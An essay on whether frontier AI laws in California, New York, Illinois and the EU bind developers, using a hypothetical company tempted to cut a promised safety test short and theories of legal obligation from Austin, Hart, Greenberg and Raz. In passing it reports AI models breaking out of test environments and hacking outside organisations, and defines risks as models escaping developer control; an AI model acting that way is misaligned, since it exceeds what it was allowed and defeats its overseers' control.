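# Can regulation bind AI developers who have reasons to disregard it?

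## The obligations, and the reasons developers have to disregard them

Frontier AI regulation governs frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California, New York and Illinois enacted such statutes in 2025 and 2026, and the European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The American statutes leave much of the safety work to the companies. A large developer has to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Whether such rules can bind a company that has serious reasons to break them depends partly on fines and inspectors, and partly on what it means for a law to bind anyone, which is an old question in legal philosophy.

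Suppose a developer has just finished training a new model. Its safety framework commits it to a two-week test before any release, to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks on its own. On the third day, the company learns that a rival will launch a comparable model on Friday. The test has found nothing alarming so far. The company can release now and finish the test afterwards, or wait eleven more days and launch second.

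### Three meanings of "binding"

Whether the rule binds this company is three separate questions. The first is whether the requirement is legally valid, meaning that it belongs to the law of the place, regardless of whether anyone obeys it or ought to. It is valid if the legislature acted within its powers, no court has struck the statute down, and the statute covers the two-week test. The second is whether the company has a genuine obligation, meaning that it ought to finish the test once all the reasons on both sides are considered. The third is whether the rule is effective, meaning that it gets the company to finish the test, whether out of fear or any other motive.

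Whether a rule is legally valid, whether it is effective, and whether anyone has a genuine obligation to do what it requires are questions that can have different answers. If the company launches on Friday, the rule has been ineffective in its case but is still law. Suppose instead that the model is a slightly trimmed version of one that passed the same test last month, and the engineers know they can learn nothing new from the test. The company might still wait the two weeks because it fears a fine or bad press. The rule would then be valid and effective, but it is at least doubtful that anyone had a genuine obligation to spend eleven more days on an uninformative test. Or suppose that a court annuls the statute tomorrow, and that the company has some evidence that its model could help make a pathogen. The company would still owe it to the people at risk to finish the test, even though no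 valid rule required it.

Validity belongs to the rule itself, so it is the same for every company the rule covers. A rule can be partly effective, as when five developers finish their tests and a sixth does not. The same rule may genuinely obligate one company but not another, because their circumstances, and therefore their reasons, differ.

Officials tend to assert the legal and moral claims together. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said AI companies have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks. His office had just subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The two claims need separate arguments,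 because a court can settle the legal one by reading a statute without settling the moral one.

### What the four laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the three state laws and the template for the others. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

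A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

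The company has other duties besides the framework. It must publish a transparency report with each new model, and a large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally. It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, or retaliate against safety staff who report violations.

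SB 53 does not specify how long any test must last. The company in the example has to test for two weeks because it wrote that into its own framework, and the statute obliges it to comply with what it wrote. If it had promised two days, it would only have to test for two days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while public bodies check their claims. The company may also amend its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and how much freedom that gives it depends on the wording. If the framework stays unchanged, though, the company will find it hard to skip the test without consequences, because its transparency report is due by launch. If it launches on Friday, it must either disclose in the report that the test is unfinished or mislead readers, which is a separate violation.

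New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's thresholds and most of its duties, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It adds a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services. Every large developer must register with the office, which can make further rules. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

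Illinois went further and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers must register from January 1, 2027, or face penalties of $1,000 a day, but the yearly audits and the duty to have and follow a framework begin only a year later.

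The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Only the European Commission can enforce these rules, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission has not yet opened a formal case against a frontier developer, though Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that it was preparing proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI.

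| Law | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Highest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Starts January 1, 2027 |
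| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |

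All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

California law already requires the company in the example to keep its promise of a two-week test. New York law will require this from January 2027, and Illinois law from January 2028. In the EU, the company would have the broader duty to evaluate its model and mitigate the risks, so a regulator would have to show that cutting the test short breached that duty.

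The state fines for breaking the publication, reporting and framework duties apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $300 million in yearly revenue that trains a frontier model must also publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it faces no fine under the three statutes if it doesn't. Its duties are still valid, but something other than these fines has to make them effective. For large developers, whose yearly revenue is above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Whether a penalty changes a developer's decision depends on the odds of paying it as well as its size.

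A developer's motive has almost no effect on the penalty. California, New York and Illinois scale the fine to the severity of the violation, and their good-faith exception covers only a company's statements, not a failure to follow its framework. A developer that cuts a required test short to save lives faces the same maximum fine as one that does it for money, unless the attorney general chooses not to sue.

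### Five reasons to release early

A company can sincerely want a rule and still have a strong case for making an exception to it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI has publicly backed SB 53 and asked the state to strengthen it, for instance by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Five kinds of reason could lead a company to break a rule it supports. They often occur together inside one company, with the sales team thinking about customers while the engineers think a required test is pointless. They are worth separating because each would take something different to remove.

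Profit is the simplest reason to disregard an obligation. Launching before a rival may bring a company customers and investors that launching second would not. A company motivated by profit weighs that gain against the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, and complies if the gain is smaller. Regulators don't have to persuade it of anything, so its compliance depends on penalties, liability and insurance, and on their ability to detect a breach.

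From outside, a company that fears losing a race can look like one that only wants profit, but its fear depends on what its rival does. If the rival also paused for two weeks, the frightened company could pause too, whereas a company interested only in profit would welcome the head start. People who would happily give up the money can also have this fear, because they think a careless competitor in the lead would endanger everyone. In 2026, after AI models had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown among American developers. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Their support for a joint slowdown suggests that these executives see their own pace as tied to everyone else's,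 but it isn't evidence that any of them would break a law to keep up. The question for regulation is whether a rule can hold when each company will comply only if the others do.

A developer may also believe that the rule is mistaken in this case. The clearest example is the trimmed-down model, where the company already knows what the test is meant to discover. A heavy enough fine would still secure compliance, but it would not answer the company's objection. A company may object even to a rule it wrote itself, because frameworks age quickly. The state laws require a review only once a year, and a test that made sense for January's model may measure the wrong thing by October. Such objections raise the philosophical questions of whether a legal rule is meant to replace its subject's own judgement, and whether lawmakers can be right to demand what a particular subject has good reason not to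 do. They also raise the practical question of how far careful wording and exemptions can reduce the problem.

A company may instead accept that the test is sound but believe that breaking the rule serves safety or the public better. Perhaps its new model is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, and criminals are exploiting those flaws this week. Bonta acknowledged, in the statement that CBS News reported, that frontier models "can be legitimate tools for cyber defense". Or the company may think its model is much safer than a rival's and want customers to adopt the safer one first. But the company judging the public benefit also stands to profit, and an outsider who sees only the Friday launch cannot tell whether it acted from conviction or greed. A fine will not reliably stop someone who thinks lives are at stake, since they may simply pay it. This reason for disregarding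 the rule raises the questions of whether law has a moral claim on people who break it conscientiously, and how much compliance can rest on something other than penalties.

Finally, the company may doubt that the rule is valid, or expect it not to stay valid for long. One developer has publicly challenged the validity of a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued to block it in December 2025, calling it an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge found that the law probably does not violate the right to free speech (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). The case is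 now on appeal. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could undo disclosure duties in all three frontier statutes, though campaigners on California's side think that unlikely. The free-speech argument is aimed at duties to publish, and running a test for two weeks is not obviously speech, so the duty in the example might survive a ruling that struck down the transparency report requirement.

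Federal law is the other source of doubt. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and an executive order of December 2025 raised the prospect of federal lawsuits against states over what it called "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws, as Davis Polk notes. A company can sue to have a court decide whether a law is valid, as xAI did. A company that instead launches without complying, because it expects the statute to be struck down, is betting that it will be and that the attorney general won't enforce a contested law in the meantime.

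## Threat, acceptance and moral obligation: three accounts of what makes law binding

Suppose the statute is valid and the company with the unfinished test knows it. California law requires eleven more days of testing, and the rival launches on Friday. Apart from the law, the company has reasons to finish the test, such as the chance that the model is dangerous, and reasons to stop. Legal philosophers disagree about what a legal requirement adds to these reasons. John Austin and Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it adds a threat. H.L.A. Hart thought it adds a standard that officials, and often other people, accept and criticise one another for breaking. Mark Greenberg thinks it is supposed to add a real moral obligation. The disagreement matters most for a developer that can easily afford the fine, because if law is only a threat, a company that pays the fine has nothing more to answer for.

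### Law as a threat

Austin, an English jurist, set out the classic version of the threat theory in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). He defined a law as a command from a sovereign, a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else. In his account, a command is a wish backed by a threat to harm whoever ignores it, and to have a legal duty is to be exposed to that harm. Austin was following Jeremy Bentham, who believed that people would usually put self-interest ahead of legal commands if there were no sanctions, as Greenberg (2016) recounts in *How to Explain Things with Force*, a review of Frederick Schauer's *The Force of Law* (2015).

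Austin held that even the smallest chance of the smallest evil is enough to create a duty. On this account, a large developer has a duty to finish the two-week test because it risks a fine of up to $1 million if it doesn't. A $100 fine would create the same duty, though the company would be less likely to obey.

Austin's account gives a stranger result for the smaller company with $300 million in yearly revenue. SB 53 requires it to publish transparency reports but sets no fine if it doesn't. Unless another law supplies a penalty, Austin would have to conclude that the company has no duty to publish them. He knew that legislatures sometimes pass laws without sanctions, and he called them "imperfect laws".

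Holmes, an American judge, advised law students in "The Path of the Law" (1897) to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares about what the courts may do to him but not about right and wrong. Such a person wants his lawyer to predict what the courts will do if he behaves in a certain way, and Holmes concluded that a legal duty is no more than such a prediction. A duty to keep a contract, for example, just means that you will have to pay damages if you break it. Holmes wanted lawyers to stop confusing legal questions with moral ones, and wasn't recommending the bad man's character.

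A bad man running the company would ask what skipping the test is likely to cost. If his lawyers think there is a one in five chance of a $1 million fine, and no other consequences, the expected cost is $200,000. He launches on Friday if being first is worth more than that. He treats the fine as a price, like a parking fee, and need not feel guilty about paying it.

The account of law as threat accurately describes how a purely profit-seeking developer reasons, and it doesn't depend on anyone having a conscience. It still has defenders, including Morrison, who argues in *The "Authority" of Law* that law is best understood as the sovereign's command backed by force, and that it makes little sense for philosophers to spend so much effort on people's reasons for obeying it.

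But most legal philosophers abandoned the theory after Hart published *The Concept of Law* in 1961. Hart pointed out that laws outlast the rulers who made them, and that a new ruler's first law is already law before anyone has formed a habit of obeying. Many laws also don't threaten anybody. Laws on contracts and wills, for example, give people powers they can use or ignore. The RAISE Act similarly gives New York's new office the power to make further rules. Austin's answer was to count the invalidity of a botched contract or will as a kind of sanction. Greenberg thinks Schauer makes the best case yet for that answer, though it stretches the idea of a threat a long way.

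Hart's most famous objection concerns a gunman who demands your wallet. Afterwards you might well say that you were obliged to hand it over, but not that you had an obligation to. The first statement describes your beliefs and motives. You thought he would hurt you, and losing the wallet seemed the lesser evil. An obligation depends on a rule, and the gunman's threat doesn't create a rule.

A developer can also be obliged to act without having an obligation to, or the reverse. If criminals stole the company's model and threatened to publish it unless the company delayed its launch by eleven days, the company would be obliged to wait but would have no obligation to. If instead the company were certain that nobody would find out it had cut the test short, it would not be obliged to wait, since it would have nothing to fear, but it would still have a legal obligation to finish the test.

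Hart used cases like this against Holmes too. People can say without contradiction that someone had an obligation but had bribed the police and stood no chance of being punished. That would be a contradiction if "obligation" meant a likely penalty. The prediction theory also doesn't help a judge decide whether to fine the company. The judge can't decide by predicting their own ruling, and will give the company's breach of the rule as the reason for any fine.

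### Law as a rule that people accept

Hart argued that a rule depends on the attitude people take towards it, rather than on threats. Someone takes the *internal point of view* towards a rule when they use it as a standard for their own and other people's conduct, and think that breaking it justifies criticism. An observer who only watched how cars moved at a junction could predict that they would nearly always stop at a red light, but would miss that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising those who don't.

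Suppose someone in a company's launch meeting proposes releasing on Friday, and the head of safety objects that the framework commits them to waiting two weeks. The others have taken the internal point of view if they treat this as a reason to wait, or at least feel they owe her an answer, but not if they only ask how big the fine is. A company can easily contain people of both kinds, and whether it follows the rule may depend on who is in the meeting.

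People can accept a rule in Hart's sense without morally approving of it. They may accept it out of habit, out of long-term self-interest, or because they want to do what everyone else does. Hart thought that a legal system exists when its officials accept shared standards for identifying valid law, the most basic of which he called the rule of recognition, and when most people obey the resulting laws for whatever reason. California's judges treat properly enacted statutes as law, and that is enough to give a developer a legal obligation under SB 53, even if the developer thinks the law is ridiculous and doesn't accept it.

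So Hart can explain how a company can have a legal obligation that it rejects and could safely ignore, which Austin and Holmes couldn't. But he hasn't shown that the company ought to do what the obligation requires. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the difference with etiquette in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). One rule of etiquette was that you should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. Someone who finds the rule silly still breaks it by writing back "Dear Anne, I'd love to", but they may have had no real reason to reply differently. A rule can apply to people regardless of what they want and still give them no reason to follow it. Foot went on to ask whether morality is any different.

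SB 53 clearly applies to the company in this sense. Engineers who have to test a slightly trimmed version of last month's model can agree that the rule covers them and still sensibly ask why they should spend eleven days on it. Schauer accepts that legal obligation amounts to no more than being covered by a rule. On his reading of Hart, as Greenberg describes it, having an obligation just means being inside some system of rules, and legal obligations are the same sort of thing as those of chess, etiquette and even fashion.

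Schauer argues that people don't often follow the law because it is the law. He agrees with Hart that there could be law without sanctions, but he thinks Hart's followers have overestimated how much obedience there would be without them, because they assume that anyone who isn't acting out of self-interest must be obeying the law. People often do what the law requires for other reasons. Almost everyone would avoid cannibalism even if it were legal, and many people refrain from theft because they think it is wrong. Schauer therefore tests whether law itself makes a difference by asking whether people follow it when all their other reasons, including moral ones, point the other way. Schauer (2016), in *A Reply to Five Friends*, maintains that without sanctions or other outside incentives, such obedience is "far rarer than is commonly supposed".

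Schauer's evidence includes several American legal requirements that more than half of the people they cover ignore when nobody enforces them. People fail to turn up for jury duty or traffic court, don't license their pets, drive alone in carpool lanes, skip fares on honor-system transport, and don't pay tax on income that nobody reports to the authorities. These are mostly minor violations by individuals, and a frontier developer with a published framework and journalists watching it is in a rather different position. Still, the figures are a bad sign for the duties that SB 53 places on smaller developers without attaching a fine. Schauer adds that where penalties are normal, leaving one out can suggest that lawmakers aren't serious.

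Greenberg uses that last observation against Schauer, arguing that the figures show what happens when one rule lacks a penalty in a country that uses penalties everywhere, not how people would behave in a society whose laws had never relied on them. The psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research Schauer criticises, also interprets the evidence differently in *Understanding the Force of Law* (2016).

Schauer's criterion is also so demanding that it would miss much of law's influence. Greenberg points out that someone might treat the law as one reason among others, and follow it when they have no settled view, without ever obeying it against their own considered judgement. An example would be a chief executive who is torn on the third day of the test and finishes it because the law requires it. It helps a regulator to have such people in charge, and there may be many more of them than people who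 would finish a test they were sure was wrong.

Greenberg's larger objection is that Schauer considers only two ways law can change what people do, by threatening them or by getting them to obey it for its own sake. Lawmakers can also change people's circumstances so that they acquire new moral reasons, which can move people who care nothing about law as such. In his rejoinder, *How (and If) Law Matters*, Schauer says that he and Greenberg still disagree on points including how law's power to give reasons is connected to a moral duty to obey it.

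### Law that is supposed to obligate

Greenberg, who teaches law and philosophy at UCLA, introduced the *concurrence hypothesis* in *The Prism of Rules* (2007), a draft he described as rough and incomplete. It holds that a legal system is supposed to work so that people are morally obliged to do whatever the law obliges them to do. The law doesn't also have to require everything that morality does. For example, you may have a moral obligation to turn up to lunch with a friend, and there is nothing wrong with the law if it doesn't require you to.

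In later work the idea became the *bindingness hypothesis*, which holds that law, by its nature, is supposed to ensure that its obligations are reliably ones people ought to fulfil, all things considered. This goes further than saying that it would be good if they were. Greenberg compares law with belief. It would be good if your beliefs made you happy, but a belief that makes you miserable isn't defective as a belief. A false belief is defective, because beliefs are supposed to be true. Similarly, he thinks a legal obligation that nobody really ought to fulfil is defective as law, even if it is convenient for the government.

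If Greenberg is right that law is by its nature supposed to bind, then the law has failed at something it was meant to do if the company has no genuine obligation to finish its test. It doesn't follow that the company has such an obligation. For Austin, Holmes and Hart, by contrast, a pointless requirement may be bad policy, but it isn't a worse example of law.

Greenberg, in *The Moral Impact Theory, the Dependence View, and Natural Law*, calls what is left when the failure happens a *paper* obligation. A sociologist can report that Jews are obligated not to eat meat with milk, meaning only that Judaism treats them as having this obligation. Greenberg insists that a merely paper obligation isn't a kind of obligation, any more than a supposed cure is a kind of cure. Anyone who can read SB 53 and the company's framework can establish that the company has a paper obligation to test for two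 weeks, but it takes a further argument to show that the company really ought to.

The 2007 draft compares law with other systems of rules to argue that law is supposed to do more than produce paper obligations. Greenberg thinks that etiquette is subordinate to morality by its own standards. Nobody who understands table manners believes that they require you to stay in your seat while another guest chokes. (He notes that not all writers agree, and mentions Foot.) The rules of a game don't compete with morality either, because players only pretend to be bound by them. In Monopoly, for example, you owe rent only for as long as you want to keep playing.

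Law differs from both. It applies to people in all parts of their lives, whether or not they want to take part, so a legal obligation can't be a pretence. Nor does it lapse whenever it would be morally better to do something else, unless the law itself contains an exception. Under SB 53, for example, a company that skips a required test because it sincerely believes the test is useless has still broken the law. Greenberg concludes that legal obligations are supposed to be genuine and to hold all things considered. He counts every genuine reason for action as part of morality, so an obligation that holds after all of them are weighed is a moral obligation.

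Greenberg's argument is weakest where it moves from how the law treats people to what the law is supposed to be. SB 53 makes no exception for useless tests, and a prosecutor won't make one either. That doesn't establish that the statute falls short of what law is supposed to be unless companies morally ought to run useless tests. Greenberg calls his argument an intuitive one, and he allows readers who resist it to take his hypothesis as describing only some legal systems, including those of the United States and Britain. SB 53 is part of the US legal system, so the narrower hypothesis would still cover it.

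### How a statute could create a moral obligation

A heavy enough threat could produce the match between law and morality that Greenberg describes. Suppose a government threatens to ruin your family unless you do something that would normally be a little wrong. You may then have a moral obligation to do it for your family's sake, which would match your legal one. Greenberg thinks this is obviously the wrong way to produce that match. It wouldn't always work, since there are things you may not do whatever happens to you, and the officials who carry out the threats need moral obligations of their own. More importantly, the law is supposed to give people reasons that aren't merely prudential.

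A fine large enough to bankrupt the company would have the same flaw. Its directors might owe it to their employees and shareholders to finish the test, but only because of the fine. They would have the same obligation if the law imposed that fine for failing to paint the office green.

Greenberg doesn't rule out sanctions, however, because a threat against other people can give you a moral reason to comply. If you know that the threat of punishment will get everyone else to pay their taxes, it becomes unfair for you to enjoy the benefits and pay nothing, even if you have no fear of the tax office yourself.

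Lawmakers could also try to make law match morality by requiring only what morality already requires. Such laws would have some use, because people are often unsure what morality requires, but they would leave out most of what legislatures do. Before there is a tax system, you may have a vague duty to help others, but not a duty to pay a particular sum to a particular fund. Similarly, a developer has a moral duty not to release dangerous models carelessly, whatever the law says, but morality doesn't set the length of the test at two weeks or the reporting deadline at 15 days. For law and morality to match in cases like these, law has to change what people morally ought to do.

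Law and moral obligation could be connected in two ways, depending on which rests on the other. Most theorists assume that the moral obligation follows from the law. On this view, people have a general moral obligation to obey the law, perhaps because they have consented, because they owe it to others who obey, or because they have a duty to support just institutions. When the legislature makes a rule, they are therefore morally obliged to follow it. The argument from consent applies more strongly to the company than to most people, since it wrote and published the two-week commitment itself. But a company that made the commitment because a statute demanded a framework might reply that it never freely consented to much. Greenberg doubts that the conditions for a general duty to obey are often met.

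He proposes that the law follows morality instead. Legislatures, courts and agencies change people's circumstances, and this changes what people morally ought to do. His clearest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Two developers might both prefer a world where everyone finishes their tests, even though each does better by launching early, whether or not the other waits. Without a law, Greenberg would say, each may be morally permitted to launch early and may even have most reason to. They also have reason to want the situation changed, but neither can change it alone. If a law makes it likely that the other will wait, each developer has most reason to finish its test, and would be taking unfair advantage of the other if it didn't. Both then end up better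 off than if each had acted on its earlier reasons.

In this example, the obligation arises because the other developer will probably wait. The statute's wording matters because it helps make that likely. If every developer ignored SB 53, this obligation wouldn't arise, however clear the text was. The company might still have other obligations. If its half-tested model could help someone make a pathogen, the company owes the people at risk more care, whatever its rivals are doing.

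### The moral impact theory

Greenberg built a full theory of law on this second direction of dependence. In *The moral impact theory of law* (2014), he argues that legal obligations are, roughly, the moral obligations that legal institutions bring about by their actions. This is a bolder claim than the bindingness hypothesis, which allows for laws that fail to bind. On the moral impact theory, a requirement that fails to bind was never a legal obligation, even if a statute appears to create it.

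His essay opens with an American case, *Smith v. United States*. Smith had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and the law increased the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug crime. Trading a gun counts as using it in the ordinary sense of the word, but Congress plausibly had in mind using it as a weapon. Greenberg says that no study of the language can settle which of these meanings counts. He would ask how people's moral obligations changed when elected representatives with these intentions enacted this text. Democracy may be a reason to follow what the legislators meant, and fairness may be a reason to follow what the public would have understood.

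The theory also allows people's legal obligations to differ from what a statute says. In another of Greenberg's examples, a legislature passes a statute that clearly sets up one scheme for dealing with a shared problem. A dominant company misreads it early on, and most people end up taking part in a scheme that differs in a small but important way. Democratic reasons support the statute's scheme, but fairness and the need to solve the problem may support the one people joined. Greenberg holds that if the second set of reasons is stronger, people have a *legal* obligation to take part in the scheme they joined instead of the one in the statute.

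Under the moral impact theory, whether the company is legally obliged to wait for the two-week test depends on how SB 53 and the company's own framework changed its moral obligations. An elected legislature chose to regulate in this way. The company chose the two-week period, announced it publicly, and may have led customers and rivals to rely on it. For a new model whose risks are still unknown, these reasons probably add up to an obligation to wait, so the theory agrees with an ordinary reading of the statute.

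The trimmed-down model is a harder case for Greenberg. If none of those reasons can justify eleven days of work from which nobody will learn anything, the company seems to have no legal obligation to do it, even though the words of its framework cover the case. It is hard to imagine a California court agreeing. The 2007 draft may offer Greenberg a reply, because it counts only the "enduring and general" part of people's moral obligations as law, which leaves out the effects of one person's unusual situation. Perhaps the general duty to finish promised tests remains law despite this company's circumstances. But then the company has a legal obligation without a matching moral one, which the theory was meant to prevent.

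### The case for the standard picture

The obvious alternative is what Greenberg calls the *standard picture*, on which the law is whatever the authoritative texts say it is. *In Defense of the Standard Picture* (Alexander 2021) argues that law consists mostly of norms that people with the authority to make law have communicated to those who must follow them. On this account, that authority traces back to a basic norm that judges and other officials simply accept, as Hart thought.

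Alexander's defence is itself a moral one. He thinks we need law because our knowledge is limited, rather than because we are bad and have to be threatened, as many people would say. If everyone knew exactly what morality required, they would also know how to deal with wrongdoers without law. But people disagree about moral principles and about the facts, which leads to mistakes and conflict and leaves them unable to predict what others will do. Law helps by settling what to do, but only if people can find out what the law is without first settling the moral question that divided them.

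Moral disagreement is a serious problem for Greenberg's moral impact theory. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether the trimmed model really needs the full test. On the standard picture, the framework requires two weeks of testing for any new release, and that settles the legal question even if they never agree on the moral one. On Greenberg's theory, they would have to work out what the company morally ought to do in light of the statute and the framework, which is very close to what they were already arguing about.

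Greenberg anticipates this objection in the 2007 draft. He replies that specific court orders, backed by force, are what end disputes peacefully, and that the content of the law is often controversial anyway. He adds that working out how a statute has changed people's obligations may be easier than working out morality from scratch, and that ordinary people can rely on experts. These replies are reasonable for a dispute that has already reached a judge, but they don't help the company much on day three, because it has to decide by Friday and a court order would come months later, if at all. Alexander seems to me to understate the problem for frontier developers, who mostly have to apply these rules to themselves.

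Alexander also accuses the theory of vicious circularity. Greenberg guards against one version of the charge. If law is the moral effect of what legislatures do, a legislature can't produce that effect by first changing the law. It has to change the facts directly, for instance by setting up a tax office or making it likely that rivals will comply.

Bill Watson's 2022 article, also called *In Defense of the Standard Picture*, mentions a different worry, that a legal community could be mistaken about its own law. On Greenberg's account, if every judge and developer in California read SB 53 one way and its moral effect were different, they would all be wrong about the law. Greenberg can accept this, but it would make the law a poor guide for a compliance department.

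The standard picture has difficulties too. In *On Moral Impact and Legal Practice*, a response to Watson, Köpcke (2023) points out that lawyers never read one text at a time. A rule about defences changes what the rule creating an offence would otherwise mean. The company's two-week promise likewise has to be read alongside the SB 53 provision that lets developers amend their frameworks. Köpcke takes this as a reason to give up the standard picture, though a defender could say that the law is what all the texts mean together.

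### Being binding and claiming to be

Other critics challenge the bindingness hypothesis itself. In *Mark Greenberg on Legal Positivism*, Barbara Levenbook argues that Greenberg's defence of it fails, and that the drawbacks of his theory outweigh the benefit of making legal obligations genuine. She sees no good reason to assume that law by its nature ensures that its obligations really bind. In his 2014 essay, Greenberg says he won't argue for the related view that legal systems are supposed to improve our moral situation. The philosopher Brian Leiter, on his blog Leiter Reports (2014), drily lists the other functions Greenberg suggests for law in that essay, such as settling disagreements and keeping government coercion within the limits of past political decisions. A law could do well at one of these and badly at another, so it matters which of them belongs to law's nature.

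Legal positivists, who hold that what the law is depends on social facts and not on its merits, have a simpler explanation of the features that impressed Greenberg, which is that law *claims* to bind people. Joseph Raz, for example, argues that legal systems claim authority over every kind of behaviour. Officials speak of duties rather than prices, and they don't accept disagreement as an excuse. All of that can be true of a system whose demands nobody has any moral reason to meet. Leslie Green describes a compatible view of norms, on which a standard can be a social norm because a society treats it as binding and presses people to conform, whatever its merits.

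The positivist reply seems to explain the evidence with fewer assumptions. When California's attorney general says that AI companies have a moral and legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks, he is claiming that the law and morality coincide. His statement doesn't prove that they do, or that the law is defective if they don't. But Greenberg's hypothesis does capture part of what a developer means when it calls a test pointless. The developer is usually objecting to the state's claim to have the authority to demand the test, as well as to the policy and its expense.

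Greenberg would say that a truly pointless requirement has failed as law, and a positivist would say that it is valid law with a false claim attached. Neither view establishes whether the test the company objects to is pointless. Someone still has to judge that, and a company that wants to launch soon is not well placed to do so.

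## Whether a legal rule replaces its subject's own judgement

Joseph Raz, one of the positivists who hold that law claims authority over people, also asked in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify someone in submitting their will to another's. He answers that a rule should sometimes replace the judgement of the person it applies to, because that person will do better by following the rule than by deciding alone. This answer fits frontier AI awkwardly, because the company usually knows far more about its model than the legislature does.

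### Reasons about reasons

The company has ordinary reasons for launching or waiting, such as the customers it could win or the harm its model might do. Raz calls these *first-order* reasons. When they conflict, the usual approach is to weigh them and do what the stronger side favours.

People can also have reasons for or against acting on their other reasons, which Raz calls *second-order* reasons. Himma (2024) retells one of Raz's examples in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, in which a woman called Ann receives a complicated investment offer that expires at midnight. It may be a very good offer, but she has had a long and upsetting day and doesn't trust herself to assess it. She turns it down without concluding that it is a bad investment, because her tiredness is a reason not to act on whatever she might conclude about it tonight.

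An *exclusionary reason* is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, and Raz thinks that orders, promises and rules provide them. In another of Raz's examples, an officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to seize a tradesman's van. When a friend gives him strong arguments against it, Jeremy admits that the friend may be right but says it isn't up to him to decide what is best. *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* (Perry, 1989) recounts Raz's sequel, in which the soldier disobeys and is right about the merits. His superior feels torn because the soldier did what was best but wasn't entitled to act on his own judgement.

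On Raz's account, an exclusionary reason always prevails over the reasons it covers, however strong they are, because it is a higher-order reason. An ordinary reason, even a very strong one, can be outweighed by a stronger one. Suppose that California's rule excludes commercial reasons for cutting a test short. The company then may not launch on Friday to gain $5 million in sales, or even $500 million.

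The excluded reasons still exist, though. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, defends Raz using Raz's own example of a parent who has promised to choose a school purely in the child's interests. If the best school is expensive and far away, the parent should choose it, but the fees and the commute are still burdens. If the best school is cheap and local, the parent is lucky. Similarly, the company still loses customers by waiting, and it is lucky if the rival's launch is delayed.

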